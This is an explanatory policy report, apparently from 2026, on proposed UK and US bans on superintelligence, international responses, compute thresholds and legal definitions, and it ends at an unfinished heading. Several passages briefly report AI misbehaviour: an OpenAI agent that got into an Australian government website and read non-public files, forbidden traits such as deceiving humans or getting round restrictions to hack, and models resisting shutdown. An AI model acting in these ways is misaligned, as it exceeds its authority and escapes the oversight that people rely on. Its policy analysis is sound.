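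The bills most likely to pass come from MPs who win an annual ballot for priority on Fridays. Parallel Parliament notes that these are often the only ones to progress, and that MPs may not have tabled a full text for the rest. ControlAI's draft is therefore the best guide to what Sobel wants, but any text the Commons debates may differ from it. The draft already has a different title, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

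Private members' bills have occasionally changed the law on contentious subjects. The Abortion Act 1967 began as one, but its sponsor had a high place in the ballot and the government gave it extra time. Sobel has neither advantage. He could reintroduce the bill in a later session. Mark Francois, a Conservative, did this with a roadworks bill that had run out of time, according to the Hansard Society (2024). Sobel could also try to add parts of his bill to a government bill, or persuade ministers to write their own.

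Sobel seems to have had such indirect effects in mind. He accepted in The House that his bill might not produce an international agreement, but said it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats". The bill did at least make ministers state a position.

In the UK, the ban has reached "bill introduced" on the scale of uptake, the same grade as in Washington. The Lords had already debated an international moratorium in January, but they had no bill before them and the debate could not end in a vote. Sobel's speech also took place in the chamber, but the Ten Minute Rule gives MPs such slots whether or not the government supports their ideas. Neither event shows that the people who control the timetable made room for a ban, as a full second reading would.

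### The letter to Burnham and the demands for regulation

Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside Foster and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

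This letter is the best evidence that the ban has support beyond its sponsor, because the signatories endorsed a particular bill and most of them can vote on legislation, unlike the former politicians who signed the 2025 statement. But only about one in twenty of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses signed. The signatories also include peers, who could vote on the bill only if it first passed the Commons. Signing the letter doesn't commit MPs to attend the second reading on a Friday.

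Other parliamentarians accepted the danger without specifically calling for a ban. Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had been a senior minister under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, wrote an open letter to Burnham and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. He urged the United Nations to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence" and argued that governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings were genuine, according to Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' commentary. Intervention could mean a ban, inspections or common safety rules.

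The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called in September for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. It was concerned with AI's threat to human rights in general, so its report does not count as support for the ban. Sobel welcomed the attention to regulation, saying that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". A ban on superintelligence would not address most of the committee's concerns, and an MP can consistently support both the ban and the proposed law.

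| Demand | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| A British ban on superintelligence and an agreement to extend it worldwide | Sobel and the signatories of the letter to Burnham |
| An international moratorium | Lord Hunt, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford |
| Binding rules on the most powerful AI | The coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians |
| International intervention of an unspecified kind | Jones |
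| A comprehensive AI law | The Joint Committee on Human Rights |

ControlAI's supporters are easy to overcount. The coalition for binding rules has well over one and a half times as many members as the letter has signatories. Some members may have missed the letter, which came out only days after the bill, but others probably want regulation rather than a ban. Adding the two figures would also count people like Sobel twice.

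### The government's position

The government had rejected the bill before Sobel presented it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. They later also rejected the emergency shutdown power. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office argued that blocking access to a system in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere.

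The same objection applies to a ban in one country. A British law would bind Google DeepMind's London laboratories, but OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States. Sobel's answer is the duty to negotiate a worldwide ban, which the government could take on without passing the rest of his bill.

By the end of November, Burnham had accepted much of the concern behind the proposed ban. He told the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair Commons committees, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable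 systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Ten months earlier, ministers had told the Lords that people disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable.

The campaign for a ban was one of several likely reasons for the change. Burnham had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said there was evidence the attackers had used AI. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July.

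Burnham proposes an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he hopes the G20 will adopt at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The announcement does not include a ban on superintelligence. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He is using the G20 presidency, as the signatories of September's letter asked, but to seek a different agreement from the one they wanted.

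The first of the four aims, according to 10 Downing Street, is that AI should follow people's wishes and that people should be able to notice and intervene when it goes wrong. This is close to a definition of alignment. Burnham asked countries to agree that AI must stay under control on the same day he cited experts who doubted that anyone would know how to control much stronger systems. If governments applied the principle strictly, they would have to stop companies from building any system that nobody could show to be controllable, which is close to what the 2025 statement demands. Burnham has not said he would go that far. He told the committee he did not want to be alarmist, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports only that he wants human control "at every level" of development.

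The government could still introduce an AI law of its own. Labour promised one under Starmer, and peers have complained that it never arrived. The government announces its bills for a new session in the King's Speech, and lawyers writing for Mondaq expect the next one no earlier than late 2027.

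## Have other governments taken up the ban, and does international competition rule it out?

Many governments outside Washington and London accept that people could lose control of advanced AI. In their most prominent statements, they ask for testing, common standards and a new international institution rather than a ban on superintelligence. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither government has described a ban as part of those talks. American officials cite competition with China as their main reason for continuing to develop advanced AI. Competition is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against several countries agreeing to stop together.

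### The call for control

The broadest response came on 21 September 2026, in the opening week of the UN General Assembly. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories included Mark Carney of Canada, Friedrich Merz of Germany and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. They represented 20 countries, not 22 as some reports said, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and the Commission is not a country.

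The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and made three requests:

- Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

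The third request comes closest to the 2025 statement, since states meeting at such a threshold could decide to stop development. But the leaders named no threshold and did not propose letting the institution stop anyone. They wanted to manage the risks rather than slow or pause AI, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

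The call neither mentions the 2025 statement nor repeats its demand, so it doesn't count as adopting it. The signatories accepted much of the statement's account of the problem but proposed a different solution. Some had experienced the danger directly. Two days after the launch, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into one of his government's websites in June and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

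Stubb would have liked a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he told Politico that the question should stay open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. He seems to have had Trump in mind. If the organisers were already softening their proposal to keep Washington interested, they had little reason to add a ban.

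António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call. A few days earlier he had listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). In his farewell address to world leaders, he asked for "responsible pacing", which means slowing down rather than stopping.

The Future of Life Institute found this encouraging but insufficient. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He did not explicitly repeat the demand for a ban on superintelligence.

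### The Security Council and the European Union

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September in a meeting chaired by France. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council's members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone". Bengio had signed the 2025 statement, but press reports of the meeting mention no proposal from him or anyone else to ban superintelligence.

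Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested banning the use of AI to make biological weapons. He gave this as an example of the "narrow" agreements that every country could support, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Most countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so they would give up very little by agreeing. A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up something their companies are trying to build.

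The governments disagreed about how much international regulation they wanted. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that the French foreign minister wanted an international framework, while his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also wanted countries to "attach equal importance to development and security", which doesn't suggest that China was preparing to stop development.

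Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any "global regulatory scheme". "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express. Supporters of a ban could use the same premise to argue that nobody should build the technology until they understand it.

The European Commission has for some time taken seriously the danger of losing control of AI. Cakirtekin (2026) reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, regarded it as one of the most serious security risks. She favoured regulation under the EU's AI Act. By September she was calling for global rules as well, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also wanted a body like the IAEA. *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*, published by caleaeuropeana.ro,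 reported that the European Parliament and national capitals were pressing the Commission to promote cooperation. The Commission is not known to have commented on a ban. Debates or motions in national parliaments may have attracted little attention abroad.

Virkkunen said at the end of September that the EU would keep seeking an international safety agreement despite American opposition, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026). But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reported that she also thinks the most important task is to develop European models faster, so that Europe does not depend on American and Chinese ones.

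Most of the 20 countries behind the September call have no company close to building superintelligence, so they would give up little by banning it at home. Fear of being overtaken can't fully explain why their leaders didn't ask for a ban. They may have worried more about losing access to American technology or annoying the US government. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, warned that month that the US would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that those companies could not beat China.

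### The fear of being overtaken

In 2023, opponents of the six-month pause such as General Nakasone and Senator Rounds argued that the American lead was too small to risk. Trump, by contrast, told the UN General Assembly in September that "We're leading now over China by a lot," and promised to keep it that way. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

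His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, makes a more defensive argument. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks.

If Trump is right about the size of the lead, the objection to a short pause is weaker, because losing six months might erase a narrow lead but not one of several years. The objection to an indefinite ban still holds, because China would eventually catch up if it carried on alone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He said this makes cooperation harder, according to VOA's *US, China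 plan AI incident channel*.

Bessent's argument is also about existing models, and a ban on superintelligence alone would leave American companies free to build better defences against them. Miotti says that ControlAI has shown congressional offices from both parties a draft American bill that would ban superintelligence while allowing work on AI for defence and economic competitiveness to continue. Bessent's objection applies more strongly to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would also pause other advanced AI.

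### The replies to the objection

Supporters of a ban reply that nobody can win this race. Miotti, like Sobel, thinks superintelligence would endanger even the country that built it, because no human could control it. His campaign depends on that claim, but his reasoning is sound if the claim is true, because a government that loses control of its own system gains nothing from having built it first.

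But the reply only works on governments that accept the claim. A government's sensible choice depends both on whether it thinks a superintelligent system can be controlled and on what its rival does.

| What the government believes | If the rival stops | If the rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The builder could control superintelligence | Carry on and win | Carry on to avoid losing |
| Nobody could control it | Stop | Stopping alone does not remove the danger, so try to make the rival stop |

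A government that thinks superintelligence is controllable has a reason to race whatever its rival does. If both governments think it is uncontrollable, each would prefer to stop, provided it can trust the other to do the same. Trump's speeches suggest that he thinks it is controllable, though he told a summit in Shenzhen in November that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop." Vance's remark is encouraging for campaigners, but it has not become the administration's policy.

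Miotti accepts that a domestic ban would not be enough. He wants the United States to combine one with bilateral agreements, "credible deterrence" against anyone who refuses, and checks that use the West's hold over advanced chips. He thinks this would take a coalition of strong countries rather than a global regulator. He does not explain what the deterrence would be. Economic sanctions might not stop a determined government, and threatening a nuclear power with force would itself be very dangerous.

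The United States does limit China's access to advanced chips. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips, an effort he thinks is probably many years behind.

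But the restrictions become less useful for enforcing a ban as Chinese chips improve. American officials have also presented them mainly as a way to stay ahead, so Beijing might doubt that a proposal to monitor its chips was about safety. China would want to check American laboratories too, but it has no similar control over their supplies. A verifiable agreement would therefore require the United States to let outsiders inspect its companies. The current administration is unlikely to accept that because it opposes international regulation.

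### What the two bills would do abroad

To address the objection about international competition, the ban bills in Washington and London would both require their governments to negotiate a worldwide ban. In the United States, that duty would fall to the proposed AI department and the State Department. Both bills would ban superintelligence at home without first requiring an international agreement.

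A legislator could instead write a ban that takes effect only once China passes an equivalent one. This would address the objection more directly, but Beijing would decide when the American law began, and laboratories could continue their work until then.

A reluctant government could also satisfy a duty to negotiate by proposing an agreement that it knew others would refuse. The duty would probably help most under a government that already wanted a deal, because it could point to its own ban when asking others to follow. Trump could negotiate without either bill. Roll Call reported that Sanders urged him in September to work with Xi Jinping on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence.

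### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

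Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not show that the two sides discussed superintelligence in the sense of the 2025 statement. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

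The White House did not announce when the incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that one likely example would be an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Verifying a ban would require much more information than this, and would require it before anything had gone wrong.

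The next exchange was due by November. Early that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

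After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. VOA noted that no written statement included this agreement. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

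There is no known public report of a separate dialogue session in November. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately or postponed their meeting.

Neither government has published anything suggesting that a ban or a pause was ever on the agenda. The understanding on military AI limits what commanders may delegate to a machine, but it doesn't stop laboratories from building more powerful machines. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their main unfinished business was tariffs, according to AsiaOne.

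## Can a ban on superintelligence be written as enforceable law?

A legislature can write an enforceable ban on very large training runs, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and the hours they run. Superintelligence is much harder to outlaw, because nobody knows how to test for it before it is built. The US and UK bills therefore also restrict precursors, the abilities and resources that could lead to superintelligence. Precursors are easier to detect, but some already exist, and critics of the US bill object that it would make present-day AI illegal.

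### Four ways to draw the line

A legislator who wanted to enforce the 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" would have to choose whether to measure power by test scores, model size or training computation. These measures can rank models differently, because a small model trained on better data sometimes outperforms a larger one.

The 2025 statement covers only AI that outperforms all humans at essentially everything. A company could build a system that outperformed every chemist, programmer and general, and still argue that the definition didn't cover it because some people wrote better novels. Both bills set a lower threshold and add further restrictions.

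| Text | Where the line falls | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not specified; the Future of Life Institute later suggested training computation |
| Statement of October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Performance against the best people in nearly every field |
| US bill | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity; systems with a precursor trait; for the pause, 10^25 operations | A system's abilities, and training computation for the pause |
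| UK bill | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities; precursors that ministers list | The harm a system could do, its progress in listed skills, and who uses computing power |

### The American definition

Sanders and Casar gave two alternative tests for superintelligence in their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. One is how a system compares with people, and the other is whether it could overpower them. They reworded both tests before introducing the bill three weeks later, as their press release in the Orlando Advocate shows.

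| | Summary of 3 September | Press release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds people | Exceeds people |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Threat to humanity | Could plan and carry out its disempowerment | Could destroy or disempower it |
| Threat to the state | Could overthrow or undermine the US government | Could overthrow the federal government |

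Most of these changes narrow the ban. A system that only equals people is no longer covered. "Undermining" the government might have included writing effective propaganda, whereas overthrowing it is a much clearer harm. If the bill itself leaves out systems that are easy to modify, as the press release does, a company could train a system to just below the threshold and let its customers modify it to exceed the threshold.

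The new wording is still hard to apply. "Human" performance could mean the average adult's or the best expert's. Leading models can already answer more questions about law, medicine and chemistry than the average adult, so they may be close to meeting the definition under the first reading. A court would also need a list of domains to decide what counts as most of them.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill on evaluating advanced AI had used a different definition, which, according to Congress Docket, includes both superhuman cognitive performance and the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. A system that answered every question brilliantly but acted only when asked might not meet that definition, though it would probably be illegal under the ban.

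### The precursor traits

The US bill also prohibits systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, who quotes the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the term means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. His article and Roll Call between them describe these five:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
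- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying the system's own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of the six traits. The ban would apply to investors and to companies that deploy a system only internally. A laboratory can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it, and a law that covered only released products would not apply to that use.

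Several of the traits need a threshold before anyone could apply them fairly. A chemistry textbook also helps people design weapons, so regulators would have to decide how much more help than a textbook is too much. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans. An assistant that rewrites its stored instructions to suit a customer has, in a weak sense, modified its own functions. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could perhaps settle such cases in its rules, but a company would want to know whether its system was covered before it risked prosecution.

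### The pause at 10^25 operations

The temporary pause has a much clearer trigger. Under the House bill, an advanced AI system is generally one whose developer used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The secretary in charge of the new department would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet come out. (Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some extra training for a particular purpose.)

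Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each usually a word or part of one. For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

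Take two models that each learn from 15 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters and the other with 405 billion:

- 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24
- 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

The smaller model falls more than a third below the threshold, so its developer could continue during the pause. The larger model exceeds the threshold by a factor of about 3.6. With this amount of training text, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The amount of text matters as well as the model's size, because the 70-billion-parameter model would also cross the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

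These numbers are realistic. In July 2024, Meta released a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on roughly this much text, that anyone could download. A university that fine-tuned its own copy during the pause would apparently break the law. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates say its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If those estimates are right, the pause in the US bill would start at about half the computation used to train GPT-4, and would therefore cover more than the pause requested in the 2023 letter. Hawley and Blumenthal set their threshold at 10^26, according to Congress Docket, so their bill would exclude both models in the example.

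Inspectors could enforce this part of the bill fairly well. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would need about a month to reach the threshold. A project of that size takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity, and the company that owns the chips usually knows who is renting them. Such projects will become easier to hide as chips get faster.

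### What the threshold misses

Training computation is only a rough guide to danger. LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on California's plans for frontier AI, expects any legal threshold based on it to misclassify systems over time. Such a threshold may cover large systems that turn out to be harmless, miss dangerous systems that needed less computation, or do both at once.

Developers keep finding methods that get the same results with less computation, so powerful systems could fall below the threshold. If the computation required halved every year, a system that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would fall below it in a little over two years. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take only about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the threshold,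 and the model might gain many of the larger model's abilities.

A model can also give better answers when it uses more computing power to produce them, which engineers call inference scaling. The threshold counts only the computing power used in training. It also doesn't count how many copies of a model work together, although the July incident that Sanders and Casar cite involved more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents. The ban on precursor traits might cover some of the systems that the threshold misses, because it is based on what a system can do.

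An international ban would have the same weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) sets out a treaty that Scher and his co-authors think would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though they accept that advances in AI or in development methods could make it less effective.

The annual adjustment in the US bill responds to this problem by letting the secretary lower the threshold as methods improve. But unless the law limited how far the threshold could move, a secretary who disliked the pause could raise it until it covered nobody.

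### The department and the penalties

The pause would last until the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to pay for the staff.

Once the rules existed, a company would submit its plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need final approval before releasing it publicly. A board of experts would advise the department. Department officials would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as the ability to resist shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence they found.

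These approvals would probably be easier to enforce than the ban on superintelligence, because a company would have to satisfy the department before going ahead, rather than a prosecutor having to prove that it broke the ban. Officials could refuse a plan because the evidence was poor, without proving that the finished system would be dangerous.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty" that would force offending companies to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

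Dissolution is such an extreme penalty that officials might hesitate to use it. Closing a company the size of Google would hurt millions of customers and shareholders who had no part in the offence. Fines that rise with a company's turnover, which ControlAI chose for Britain, would be easier to impose.

### The British definition

ControlAI's UK draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the harm it can cause rather than by comparison with human intelligence. A superintelligence is a system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through an ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill that Sobel introduced has practically the same definition, according to the law firm Pinsent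 Masons.

A judge applying this definition wouldn't have to decide what intelligence is or how many domains there are. Officials also have long experience judging threats to national security.

But the definition covers some systems that few people would call superintelligent. A program that could disable every police radio in the country might qualify even if it could do nothing else. The word "circumvent" is especially easy to satisfy, since an AI agent that hacks into a government website has arguably circumvented the authorities already. An OpenAI agent hacked into one in Australia in June 2026. Whether such a system met the UK definition would depend mainly on whether the damage it could do was serious enough.

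The ban could also cover too little. A system that outperformed every scientist would be legal if it could not defeat the authorities. Many researchers would doubt that such a capable system would be unable to defeat them, but a prosecutor would have to show how it might.

The draft also applies to the government. An army laboratory could not legally build superintelligence for national defence, even if its staff were sure they could control it, because the draft defines superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of whether people can control it.

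### How Britain would control precursors

ControlAI divides precursors into three kinds, and the home secretary would have to list certain examples of each in regulations.

| Precursor | Examples the home secretary must list | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Large providers must keep records of their customers |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions against improving them |
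| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody in the UK may pursue it |

Under the draft, the home secretary would designate important providers of computing power, who would have to record each customer, how much the customer used and, as far as they knew, what for. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips to break the law. Banks have similar duties to watch for money laundering. Inspectors could then see who was able to train large models, even though the draft sets no compute threshold above which a model is too large.

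The rules on skills apply only to what a system can do independently. A person who merely supplied resources or carried out the system's instructions would not count as in control. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for getting better at the listed skills. They would also have to watch for other abilities that might carry over to those skills, since a model that became much better at ordinary programming would probably become better at hacking too.

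These precautions could therefore restrict a lot of normal AI development. The home secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduced the danger and why the rules went no further than necessary. The home secretary would also have to review that explanation at least every six months.

The British bill would thus constrain companies more than the lack of a pause suggests. Its main offence, facilitating superintelligence, would include deliberately trying to materially improve a listed skill. The draft rules out good intentions as a defence, so a security company could not defend itself by arguing that it had trained a better hacking model to protect its customers. But most of this depends on regulations from the home secretary, and the draft sets no deadline for making them.

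An individual convicted of the main offence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and more for each day the offence continued. The court would also order the model, its training data and the hardware to be destroyed, except for anything needed as evidence. Automating AI research would carry the same penalties.

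Under the draft, inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's models. They could bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, presumably so that it could not train later models to pass them. The home secretary could halt an activity for up to six months at a time if a system's abilities were nearing a dangerous level, even if nobody had broken the law. The draft would also require schemes to protect whistleblowers and people who reported their own accidents. Inspectors might need such tips because a dangerous result can look like an ordinary computer file.

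Offences would cover only work that took place at least partly in the UK. The chief executive of an American company could break the law by directing a project at its London laboratory, but not by running the same project entirely in California.

The draft needs some editing. For example, the clause on fines for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence. A parliamentary committee could easily fix that, but deciding how much improvement in a skill is "material" would be harder. The draft's test is whether an expert would consider the increase meaningful, and experts could disagree.

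### Are systems already in use illegal?

Schlangen argues that the US bill would outlaw models that companies already have. As evidence, he cites the sponsors' press release, in which they say that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both as forbidden traits.

Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Companies could dispute whether this use of AI "greatly" accelerates research. But Schlangen points out that the bill also forbids systems that "automate" research, and sets no threshold for how much they must automate.

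This objection is strong because the sponsors can't easily reject it without retracting their own warnings. The pause would not apply to systems that were already on the market, but the precursor ban covers possessing and deploying a system. Developers might have to withdraw today's strongest models if those models have even one forbidden trait.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but in the press release he promised that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including the ability of AI to develop new AI instead of humans. The bill is therefore partly meant to stop some of what current models do. Supporters can reasonably defend that as a response to the July incident, but it goes beyond a ban on superintelligence.

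The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests a compromise, in which a company could keep a model after removing the forbidden capability. Companies could comply more easily if the law judged models by their behaviour. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but the underlying ability often remains, and a clever user may find a way to use it. A rule against the ability itself would therefore be much stricter.

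Some of the vagueness would be easy to reduce. Schlangen notes that the US bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, although Casar describes it as one of the bill's targets. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how that ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill.

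ControlAI offers a fuller definition that he could borrow. Its draft lists work such as choosing research questions, designing and training models, and generating data to improve them. The work counts as automated if an AI system shapes the goals or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. This distinguishes a programmer who uses AI to write code from a laboratory that lets AI run the research. But a manager might make the whole process legal by approving every proposal without reading it, because the draft's rule against nominal human involvement applies only to skills.

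The phrase "could lead to" is a more serious legal problem for the US bill, because almost any improvement in reasoning or programming could lead to superintelligence eventually. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury. The justices objected that judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A judge who had to guess whether a trait could lead to superintelligence would face a similar difficulty, though the bill's list of specific traits is easier to defend.

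### Proving what a system could do

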